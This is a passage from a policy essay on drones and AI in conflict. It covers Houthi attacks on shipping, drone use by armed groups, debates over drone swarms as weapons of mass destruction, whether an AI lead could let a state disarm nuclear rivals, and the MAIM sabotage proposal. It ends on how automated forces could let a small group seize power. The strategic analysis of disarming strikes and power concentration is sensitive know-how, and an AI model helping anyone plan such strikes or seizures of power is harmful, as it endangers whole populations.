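The Houthis seized a cargo ship, the *Galaxy Leader*, in November 2023 and presented their attacks on shipping as support for Gaza. They have since targeted more than 100 merchant ships, sunk four and killed at least eight seafarers, according to gCaptain's *Houthis Escalate Saudi Shipping Campaign With VLCC Strike*. They used missiles and explosive boats as well as drones. *A Red Sea hall of mirrors* (2025), by the conflict-data group ACLED, found that only 17 per cent of the commercial ships attacked had publicly known links to Israel, the United States or Britain.

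A modest number of hits had a very large effect on shipping. The White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025) put traffic through the Red Sea at about 10,000 ships a year, down from 25,000. The detour around Africa adds 10 to 14 days to a voyage. Much of the damage came from higher insurance costs. In December 2023 an advisory committee of London insurers enlarged the area it considered high-risk, and war-risk premiums rose by 900 per cent within weeks. ACLED found that the number of attacks made little difference to the number of ships after that. BIMCO's *Suez Canal transits still 60% down* (2026) reported that traffic through the Suez Canal was still 60 per cent below its 2023 level in the first week of 2026, more than three months after the last attack.

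Opposing the campaign was expensive too. ACLED recorded 774 US airstrike events between January 2024 and May 2025, with at least 550 victims. In April 2024 the US Navy secretary, Carlos Del Toro, said the Navy had used nearly $1 billion of munitions in the region over six months, including missiles fired at Iranian weapons. Horowitz and Schwartz put the combined cost to shipping companies and the US Navy in the billions.

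The Houthis paused several times, and the timing gives some idea of what influenced them.

| Date | What happened | What the Houthis did |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | US and British airstrikes | Kept attacking ships |
| May 2024 | Yemen's government restricted their finances and US strikes intensified | Attacked more commercial ships in one week than ever before |
| July 2024 | A Saudi-brokered deal lifted the restrictions | Paused for two weeks, and stopped attacking merchant ships by December |
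| March to May 2025 | Heavy US bombing, then a truce brokered by Oman | Spared American ships but went on attacking Israel |
| July 2025 | No new deal | Resumed attacks on merchant ships, reportedly sinking two |
| November 2025 | A ceasefire in Gaza | Declared an end to attacks on ships |
| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked Iran | Decided to resume, according to two Houthi officials |

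Deals brought clearer pauses in Houthi attacks than bombing did, though the bombing probably still destroyed some of the Houthis' weapons and may have made a truce more attractive to them. But the deals were narrow and did not bind everyone. A security expert told ACLED that hardline Houthi factions had carried out the August 2024 attack on the oil tanker *Sounion* to disrupt talks then under way.

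The fighting that broke out between the Houthis and Saudi Arabia in July 2026 gives little support to the idea that a group becomes easier to deter when it gains territory and has more to lose. The Houthis have taken Yemen's Red Sea coast and struck Saudi oil sites, airports and office towers, according to gCaptain's *Houthis Order Ships to Leave Saudi Red Sea Ports After Hodeidah Airstrikes* (2026). In November they threatened to hit Saudi ports if Saudi Arabia bombed the port of Hodeidah, through which most of northern Yemen's food arrives. The Saudi-led coalition bombed it anyway. The Houthis then ordered ships out of Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports and claimed a strike on Jeddah, though The DeepDraft's *Houthis Order Ships Out of Saudi Red Sea Ports* (2026) notes that Saudi Arabia had not confirmed any damage. Both sides attacked despite the threat to their own valuable ports.

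An earlier truce between them lasted four years, so some mixture of fear and bargaining can prevent fighting for a time. Shipping companies also seem to think the Houthis can choose their targets. According to gCaptain's *Red Sea Crisis*, Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd returned three more of their joint services to the Suez Canal in the middle of this war.

### Other groups, and how much autonomy they use

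Other armed groups have used drones on a smaller scale:

- *Islamic State* carried out more than 100 drone attacks in a single month during the battle for Mosul in Iraq. *Moving Targets* (2025), published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, concludes that its drones caused alarm and delay but little serious damage, and that American jamming largely defeated them.
- *Hezbollah* killed four Israeli soldiers and wounded about 60 people with a drone at an army base near Binyamina in October 2024.
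- *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces* (RSF), a paramilitary force at war with the army, struck Port Sudan from more than 1,000 kilometres away. In Bateman and Feldstein (2026), *Are All Wars Now Drone Wars?*, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment partly credits relentless drone strikes for the RSF's capture of the city of El Fasher.
- *In the Sahel*, JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, has dropped explosives from small commercial drones on soldiers and militias in Mali and Burkina Faso.
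- *Mexican cartels* do the same to police, soldiers and rivals. Mexico's army counted 260 such attacks between January and mid-August 2023.

Very little of armed groups' drone use has involved autonomous weapons. People piloted the small drones, and Shahed-type drones normally fly to a place that a person chose before launch. In 2020 Kallenborn knew of no armed group that had built a true swarm. The 13 drones that attacked two Russian bases in Syria in 2018 flew together but did not coordinate with one another. HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms* still treats "killer cartel swarms" as a future prospect. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writes that even in Ukraine people still pilot most small attack drones, except during the last part of the flight.

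The best-known possible exception is from Libya in 2020, where a UN report said Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones "hunted down" retreating fighters. Russell (2022) treats this as proof that fully autonomous weapons are in use. But The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* points out that nobody has established whether the drones' autonomous mode was switched on. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn says the incident is not a clear example of autonomous weapons use. The drones also belonged to the side of Libya's internationally recognised government, so the case is little evidence of what armed groups can do.

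### Whether swarms would be weapons of mass destruction

The weapons most feared in the hands of armed groups are small autonomous drones designed to kill people, which no such group is known to have. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, argues that these drones would be weapons of mass destruction because they need no supervision, so one person could launch as many as they could obtain. The drones could be small and cheap but still deadly, so factories could make them in enormous numbers. If defences could not stop them, a few people could kill a great many. Russell adds that the killing could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without crossing a threshold as obvious as the first use of a nuclear weapon.

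Kallenborn reaches a similar conclusion using three criteria for what sets weapons of mass destruction apart: how much harm they do, whether they can spare civilians, and whether they kill in an unusual way, such as through disease or radiation. He argues that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms meet the first two criteria, because a large enough swarm could cause any number of casualties and current software cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. Swarms do not meet the third criterion.

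Kallenborn's point about numbers is weak by itself, because enough rifles could also kill any number of people. A swarm differs from 10,000 rifles only if it does not need 10,000 people to use it, so his case depends on Russell's claim about supervision.

That claim is logically correct, but armed groups have not reached that point yet. *Swarming Terror* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) cites an estimate that a pilot's performance collapses beyond about four drones at once. A group with 50 drones would therefore need about 13 pilots, which is hard for a small cell trying to stay secret. Autonomy would remove this limit, but coordinating many drones takes much more advanced software than flying one. Choussat replies that indiscriminate killing needs much simpler software than fighting on a battlefield, because the software does not have to recognise friendly troops, decoys or the weak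 points of a tank. This answers the technical objection well, but it describes a cruder weapon than the one Russell fears most, a swarm that could pick out all the members of an ethnic group.

The second objection is about payload and range. Affordable drones carry a few pounds at most, and Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek ask why terrorists would not simply use a truck bomb like the one that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. The usual reply is that many small charges can threaten more people than one large one. A reader commenting on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* makes this point but concedes that a truck may be easier for terrorists. Small drones also run out of power within minutes, and each way around that requires more equipment and planning, which favours states over small groups.

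In 2017 Russell and others released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which unknown attackers use tiny drones to kill politicians and students. Paul Scharre objected that the film assumed governments would mass-produce such drones, fail to keep them from terrorists and have no effective defences, and that terrorists could organise large, coordinated attacks. He said these assumptions ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

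Russell and three colleagues answered him in an article excerpted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). They noted that factories were already making small anti-personnel drones, and that Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could probably have bought millions of autonomous ones if they had been on the black market. They were right about mass production, since Ukraine and Russia now each make millions of small attack drones a year, though people pilot most of them. The argument about Islamic State is less persuasive, because the group was rich from ruling cities and oil fields, which its enemies could find and retake. A group that stays hidden usually has much less money.

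Defences are harder to judge. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 anti-drone systems on the market, far more than exist against nuclear or biological weapons. The reply to Scharre cited the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective by the end, worse than when the bombing began nine months earlier. Ukraine has done far better. *Moving Targets* reports that it at one point intercepted over 90 per cent of Shaheds, but these are large and fly fairly predictable routes. Choussat argues that defences against much smaller drones can protect particular sites but not a whole city, with its many buildings and blocked lines of sight. He is probably right about most cities today, since few have any such defences.

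Most armed groups prefer simple tools that they know will work. One exception was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which sought chemical and biological weapons to cause mass death. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people, far fewer than the truck bomb in Oklahoma City. The more common danger is probably an attack with one or two ordinary drones. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, finds that lone attackers and small cells increasingly try to use drones, and that these weapons can cause a good deal of fear despite their small payloads.

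A drone weapon of mass destruction is therefore plausible, but a state is likely to have it first. Choussat himself expects such weapons to be most useful to rogue states that want a deterrent without nuclear weapons. Kallenborn doubts they would deter well, because an enemy might expect to stop them. Other governments could threaten the state that built the swarm, but threats would help less once that state had passed the weapons to an armed group.

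### Free spread or patronage

The long-range drones that have done the most damage came mainly from states. *Moving Targets* reports that Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis have access to Iranian drone technology. In Sudan, according to Feldstein, the RSF received Chinese Wing Loong II drones through the United Arab Emirates (UAE), while the army got drones from Egypt, Türkiye and Iran. The UAE denies arming the RSF.

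The small drones that Islamic State, JNIM and the cartels have used are mostly consumer products. DJI, a Chinese company, has about 70 per cent of the world market. Armed groups can buy its drones through shops and middlemen without the company's support or knowledge.

| Type of drone | Who supplies it | Whom a victim could threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Small commercial drones | Shops and online sellers | The group itself, if the victim can find it |
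| Long-range attack drones | Iran, though the Houthis also build their own versions | Iran, with less effect as local production grows |
| Large military drones | States such as China, Türkiye and the UAE | The supplier, if other governments are willing to quarrel with it |

Threatening a sponsor works only if the sponsor controls the group. *Houthis Signal Renewed Red Sea Shipping Attacks After U.S.-Israeli Strikes on Iran* (Morgan, 2026) quotes two officials who gave the attack on Iran as the reason for the Houthis' decision of February 2026, which suggests a close bond with Iran. But the attack seems to have encouraged the Houthis instead of restraining them. The Houthis also have their own reasons to fight. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict in Yemen and the Red Sea*, the surge of May 2024 followed a dispute over Yemeni banking, and the Houthis announced their 2026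 blockade of Saudi Arabia after the bombing of Sanaa's airport.

A sponsor may find it easier to keep a group from getting better weapons than to stop it from using those it already has. Horowitz and Schwartz note that the Houthis make their own versions of Iranian designs, so cutting off Iran's shipments would hurt them without disarming them. The RSF probably depends more on its supplier, because it is unlikely to be able to build a large military drone itself. Pressure on the UAE might therefore achieve more, but many of the governments that could apply it value the UAE as a partner.

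### The attribution problem

A sponsor can also hide behind an armed group. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais in Saudi Arabia and temporarily stopped more than half of the country's daily oil output. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek write that later evidence pointed to Iran. Even a victim that is fairly sure who attacked may hesitate to start a war when another party has publicly claimed responsibility.

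The 2026 fighting has produced more attacks for which responsibility was unclear or disputed. Saudi Arabia and its partners accused the Houthis of working with Iraqi armed groups to attack the kingdom's main oil hub from Iraq. The victim of such an attack could hold the Houthis, the Iraqi groups, Iraq or Iran responsible. The Houthis blamed Saudi Arabia for bombing Sanaa's airport and fired on a Saudi airport in response, although Yemen's government said its own forces had carried out the bombing. DW also describes an attack on a ship in the Red Sea that no group immediately claimed. The gunmen came in an ordinary small boat, so the problem is not limited to drones.

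Drones make it harder to identify an attacker because the attacker can be far away and because dozens of groups and states use the same models and parts. It is easier to tell from the wreckage who made a drone than who launched it. But many groups want credit for their attacks, and a terrorist organisation that seeks attention may film its attack and publish the video. Identification is therefore hardest when states use groups as cover or when criminals want to stay unknown.

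### Whether governments gain more than their opponents

AI and drones may help governments more than the armed groups they fight. Feldstein says AI let Israel generate targets in Gaza about ten times as fast as before. He calls the result "an offensive slaughter" rather than the stalemate seen between evenly matched armies. Governments have the intelligence data and computing power that such systems need, and they can buy large drones openly. Many people credit drones with helping Sudan's army retake the capital, Khartoum. Mali's army used Turkish drones in the campaign that recaptured Kidal, a rebel stronghold, in November 2023.

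Autonomous weapons could widen this gap. The National Interest article suggests that a regime trying to crush domestic opponents may not mind weapons that sometimes kill the wrong people. A government that already controls a city would also have fewer problems with supplies, range and secrecy than a terrorist cell.

The main gain for armed groups is reach. The RSF could not have sent soldiers to Port Sudan, nor the Houthis to Riyadh, but each could strike from the air. Their opponents then had to defend places that had been safe for years. *Saudi-led coalition strikes Hodeidah port after Riyadh attack* (AlTaher, 2026) reports that drones reached the area of Ras Tanura, on Saudi Arabia's east coast, before the defences destroyed them. Others got through, and after deadly strikes on Riyadh's main airport in October 2026, airlines cancelled most international flights there, even though Saudi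 Arabia has one of the world's largest military budgets.

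## Whether one state could gain a decisive lead

Drones let small states and armed groups hit places that had been safe for years, but they cannot disarm a great power. Some AI researchers think a great power with much better AI than its rivals could disarm them all. It would then have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to prevail over every rival and keep doing so.

### The argument in four steps

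Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks a lead of months could be decisive, made this argument in a 2024 series of essays. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also emphasizes it in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026).

1. *AI speeds up research, including research on AI.* Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion" once AI systems design their successors. Amodei thinks that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" may be only a year or two away.
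2. *A small lead therefore grows.* *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains the reasoning. When AI does the research, a shortage of human experts no longer holds progress back, so whoever gets there first pulls away. It quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".
3. *The lead becomes weapons, production and plans.* Amodei imagines 100 million AI geniuses, with 10 million working on strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture, 10 million on new weapons and so on. A country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War.
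4. *Rivals cannot catch up or retaliate.* Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors, and robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, could overcome even a nuclear deterrent.

Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the chip controls he recommends, so his estimate of the value of a lead calls for some of the same caution as Palmer Luckey's claims about drones.

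### From better AI to better armed forces

AI speeds up some kinds of research. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, gives the example of predicting the shapes of complex proteins. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to match the accuracy of AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind. Generous, Cook and Pruet expect AI to be especially useful where researchers can easily check an answer, as with the design of an explosive charge. A plan for a strike on another country's nuclear forces is much harder to check, because nobody can test it in full beforehand.

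It is less clear that a small lead would grow. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path three months behind, about the lag of the best open-weight models in 2025. If AI research becomes ten times faster for both, the rival still reaches each point three months later. But those three months are now equal to two and a half years of research at the old pace, close to Amodei's three years. The leader would have only three months to use this advantage, unless it could also slow its rival or run far more chips.

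Three months is very little time to build anything large. The US Navy began its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Replacing the Patriot interceptors used in the Iran war will also take years. AI might shorten these times, but a factory still has to order machines, get materials and train workers.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the policy researcher Govind Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth, even without better robots, because so much of that cost is office work. His evidence is the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which devote 28 to 48 per cent of their spending to research and development, 21 to 22 per cent to administration and sales, and 31 to 51 per cent to production and launches.

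These figures support a smaller saving than Pimpale predicts. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would still be 31 to 51 per cent of what they were. For total costs to fall to a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Some of that may be possible. Pimpale notes that a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The cost of welding, assembly and raw materials will be harder to cut without robots.

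Armed forces also have to learn to use what they buy. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers leadership in the technology less than half of the task. The Pentagon's trouble in fielding even a few thousand cheap drones on time supports this view. A sudden lead would probably show up first in software for hacking or analysing satellite images, because it needs no new factory. A lead of a few months might therefore give a state better intelligence and stronger cyberattacks, but probably not a much larger arsenal. A lead of several years could give it the larger arsenal as well.

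### Why nuclear weapons are the main check

Amodei's comparison of Marines with swordsmen leaves out nuclear weapons, which would make a state very dangerous to attack even if its other forces were far weaker. James Fearon, whose work on bargaining explains why states fight, takes this view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that a state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival even if it had enormous economic and military advantages from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

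Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that Washington can force neither Russia nor North Korea to give way on matters they consider vital. This is despite the American economy being about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together being about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Winter-Levy says that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run more risk.

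A leading state could escape this check only by taking away its rival's second-strike capability. It would have to find and destroy the rival's weapons, stop the order to fire them, or intercept the missiles that survived.

### What a disarming strike would need

*Submarines* are the hardest weapons to find because they can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale also describes satellite lasers that might, in clear weather, detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, and underwater drones that would then follow it.

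Horowitz doubts that such drones could follow submarines reliably, because the drones are small, have little power and cannot easily send signals through water. A defender could also use decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or keep its fleet near home, where its own sensors and ships protect it. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy did track Soviet submarines well, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the navy could not have destroyed all of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces.

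Russia and China both have mobile launchers, which are lorries that carry nuclear missiles. AI is well suited to finding them, because the United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can study, and China has paraded its launchers in public. The attacker's weapons must also arrive before the launcher has moved far. If the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres. A missile fired from a nearby submarine on a low path might take 10 minutes, which shrinks the area to about 140 square kilometres. The defender can hide roads under netting, build dummy launchers or drive faster, all without advanced AI.

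Missile silos stay in one place, but their missiles can launch quickly, and only a near-direct hit destroys a silo. Pimpale expects missiles to become accurate enough to make such hits. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than the tens of millions that Cold War plans would have killed. He thinks this would weaken leaders' moral reluctance to attack.

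*Command systems* pass on the order to retaliate. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, too deep for a nuclear explosion to destroy. Cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker disrupt these systems, and the hardest to judge from outside. It might delay an order long enough for other weapons to arrive. But an attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and a government that found the software might think a nuclear attack had begun. Silencing the leaders may not prevent retaliation either, since British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for the commander if the country has been destroyed.

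*Missile defence* would have to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. AI could help tell real warheads from decoys, although rivals would try to hide or falsify the data needed to train it. Cost has been the greater obstacle. In Pimpale's example, an attacker can build another missile for $1 million while an interceptor costs $10 million, a cost-exchange ratio of 10. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 0.1. A state could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival might respond with weapons that avoid missile defences, such as Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo, or smuggle bombs in as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia.

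All of this has to work at once. Suppose a country has 10 missile submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying all 110 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 5.5 |
| 99 per cent | 33 per cent | 1.1 |
| 99.9 per cent | 90 per cent | 0.1 |

A single surviving submarine might carry 200 warheads, and a missile defence that stopped 90 per cent of them would still let 20 through. The submarines' chances of survival would be correlated, because a breakthrough in sensing could expose the whole fleet and a countermeasure the attacker had not noticed could save it.

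### Whether deterrence would hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, mainly because an attacker needs near certainty, while the defender only needs to create doubt. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. To order an attack, the president would have to risk American cities on a system that nobody had tried in a real attack. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union after 1945, although it had far less to fear then.

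Pimpale grants that nobody could carry out such a strike now, but he thinks expense has been a bigger obstacle than physics. If the leader can add interceptors more cheaply than its rival can add missiles, the rival falls further behind as both buy more, so he thinks a bigger arsenal would protect the rival only for a while.

Much of this disagreement is about time. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than other states can adapt. Thousands of new satellites or interceptors would be visible for years before they were ready, so rivals would have time to respond. But better analysis of data a state already collects could open a short "window of vulnerability" without the other side knowing. Generous and colleagues add that nuclear forces change slowly, since even modest changes to American warheads usually take a decade. They favour developing many different means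 of retaliation, but admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

The two sides also differ over how much success an attacker needs. Many academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. American policymakers have long put some value on limiting the damage, reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leading state with this view might take more risks in a crisis long before it could disarm its rival completely.

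Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is the stronger one when applied to large and varied arsenals like Russia's, at least while the gap in AI is months rather than years. Pimpale's warning is more relevant to small arsenals and to a gap that lasts a decade. For example, Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding submarines would matter more to Britain than to Russia.

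### How confidence affects caution

Even if deterrence holds, states that fear losing it may make retaliation more certain in ways that also make an accidental nuclear war more likely. A government might give more officers the authority to launch, or fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that more countries might build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically, perhaps unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals.

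In his theory of strategic stability, Horowitz expects states that are sure of their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces, because they have little to gain from a faster but less reliable system. A state that fears a disarming strike has more reason to automate its warning systems or to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

He also expects the danger to change as a technology matures. At first, people trust it too much and stop checking it for mistakes. After some accidents they may trust it too little, and ignore a tool that could have given them more time to identify a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes to match what the technology can do. The danger is greatest when governments are enthusiastic enough to install AI but have not yet solved its safety problems.

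Some of the evidence fits the theory. The United States says it will keep a person involved in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has shown more interest in nuclear-armed drones. Horowitz thinks North Korea and Pakistan might also be more tempted by automation, but he acknowledges that AI is too new in nuclear forces to test the theory properly. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and still developed a dead hand, so a large arsenal does not guarantee that leaders will feel safe.

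If Horowitz is right, a state that uses AI to hunt its rival's submarines may make itself less safe, because the rival may respond by automating more of its nuclear decisions.

### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A state that expects a rival to overtake it permanently may prefer to fight now. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, because nobody could hold the leader to a promise not to use its AI against others.

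People have considered preventive attacks on rival states before. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell raised the idea of preventive war against the Soviet Union and that American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme, but the United States did neither.

Some invented numbers show why such an attack is hard to justify. Suppose a government values its independence at 100 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Bombing its rival's data centres would mean a loss of 20 and a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, so the expected loss is 20 + 50 = 70. If the bombing is certain to work, the government should attack once it is more than 70 per cent sure that its rival would otherwise dominate it. If the bombing has only an even chance of working, its expected benefit is at most 50, so attacking is never worthwhile. The leading state's nuclear weapons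 therefore help to protect it while it builds its lead.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) also conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that such a war is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. One possible reason is that a state with AGI knows what it would lose and may have new weapons to attack with, while a state that is behind has to guess what its rival will be able to do.

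In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it expects a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which racing governments have strong reasons to avoid.

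### The proposal for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence based on this fear. It predicts that great powers will sabotage any rival that seems close to controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If every government knows this, none should try to gain that control. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

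Under the plan, a state would start with spying and cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only if those failed. The plan also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, the plan relies on sabotaging a rival's project before it succeeds.

Critics doubt that governments could tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. False alarms are just as serious. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of being close to superintelligence in a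 given year, and that spies detect 90 per cent of real cases but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. Only about a third of alarms would be real, so a government that acted on all of them would usually attack a country that was not close.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that poor visibility into rivals' AI programs makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their deterrence plan. They want governments to agree on inspections, and think the threat of sabotage would give rivals a reason to accept them. This is plausible, but the threat would exist before the inspections, so the early years would be the most dangerous.

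The second dispute is about red lines, the actions that would trigger sabotage. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts the plan with nuclear deterrence, where a launched missile is an unmistakable signal. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a large group of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits, since no rival has shut down the American power grid even though Washington has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. But a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid is obvious. Crossing the line they propose would be harder to notice, because AI companies already use AI in much of their research and the change would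 look like a gradual increase in AI's share of the work.

To deter a rival, a threat must also make defiance worse for it than compliance. Researchers at RAND led by Iskander Rehman object that a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. This makes sabotage look more like a way to delay a rival than a reliable way to deter one.

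The most serious objection to sabotaging a rival's AI development is the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance is the aggressive act, which makes sabotage self-defence. In September 2025 they compared their plan to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Five months later those efforts had escalated into the 2026 war. Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both do. A cyberattack that spoils a training run might stay below the level of war, but missile strikes, the plan's most extreme step, probably would not.

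Other researchers want to avoid threats of attack altogether. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint and reassurance. RAND proposes a strategy called AGI Rideout, which would make American AI systems harder to disrupt and develop defences against a rival's AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

### States without nuclear weapons

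A lead that could not defeat Russia or China might still be enough to defeat most other countries, because they have no nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which leaves nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which overcomes it. Subnuclear dominance would be much easier to achieve, because the leader would not have to find its rivals' nuclear-armed submarines.

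Goldstein and Salib argue that other countries' nuclear weapons would be of limited help against a state with AGI. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine's fate did not matter enough to the United States for a nuclear threat to be believable. A state with AGI might therefore win one war after another against smaller countries while leaving its nuclear-armed rivals alone. They suggest that if the United States lost the race to AGI, it could still defend its own territory but probably could not stop China from expanding in the South China Sea.

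The small state's drones could still inflict heavy losses during an invasion and make the country harder to occupy afterwards. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both. In those wars, occupying and governing a hostile country was harder than destroying its forces. But the American forces had no AI able to find every drone crew within hours, or robots to hold a town. A leading state that had both, and could replace its losses faster than its neighbour, might succeed where earlier great powers failed, though no war has yet tested this.

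A country behind the leader in military AI could join an alliance for protection, build its own nuclear weapons or side with the leader. States that balanced against the leader could pool their chips and research, or withhold supplies, as the Netherlands could with its chip-making machines. They could also turn to sabotage, which Hendrycks and Khoja defend as a way to preserve some balance of power.

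A coalition to balance against a leading state takes years to build. If the lead grew within months, weak states would have little time to form one and good reason to side with the leader instead. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both count on states doing so. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that other states would be worse off outside. Aschenbrenner would wait until an American victory was certain, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. The commitment problem could defeat this offer, because China would have to trust a much stronger rival to keep its promise.

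States without nuclear weapons are more likely than Russia or China to accept such an offer, because they can do less to resist. But by Walt's balance-of-threat theory, even weak states would have a reason to resist a leader that used its advantage to take territory.

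## Concentration of armed force inside a state

A balance of power between states does not prevent a state's forces from being used against its own people. Suppose two rival countries each have 100,000 attack drones and 50,000 pilots, and neither could win a war against the other. If software replaces all but 50 of the pilots on each side, the two countries are still evenly matched. But a general who wanted to use the drones against parliament would need the help of 50 people instead of thousands.

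Rivalry could push both countries to automate their forces, because an army that keeps a pilot for every drone may lose to one that doesn't. Deterrence between the two would not protect people from their own government's automated forces. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that Amodei, who wants the United States to stay ahead of China, concedes that "the Chinese people themselves" are likeliest to suffer from their government's use of AI for repression.

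### The refusal argument

The worry about robot forces rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can seize or keep power against strong opposition without armed force.
2. Armed force has always needed the cooperation of many people.
3. Those people sometimes refuse, and rulers have to allow for it.
4. AI could do their work, and would refuse only if someone had built it to.

If all four are true, a small group in control of the AI could take or keep power that soldiers would have denied it.

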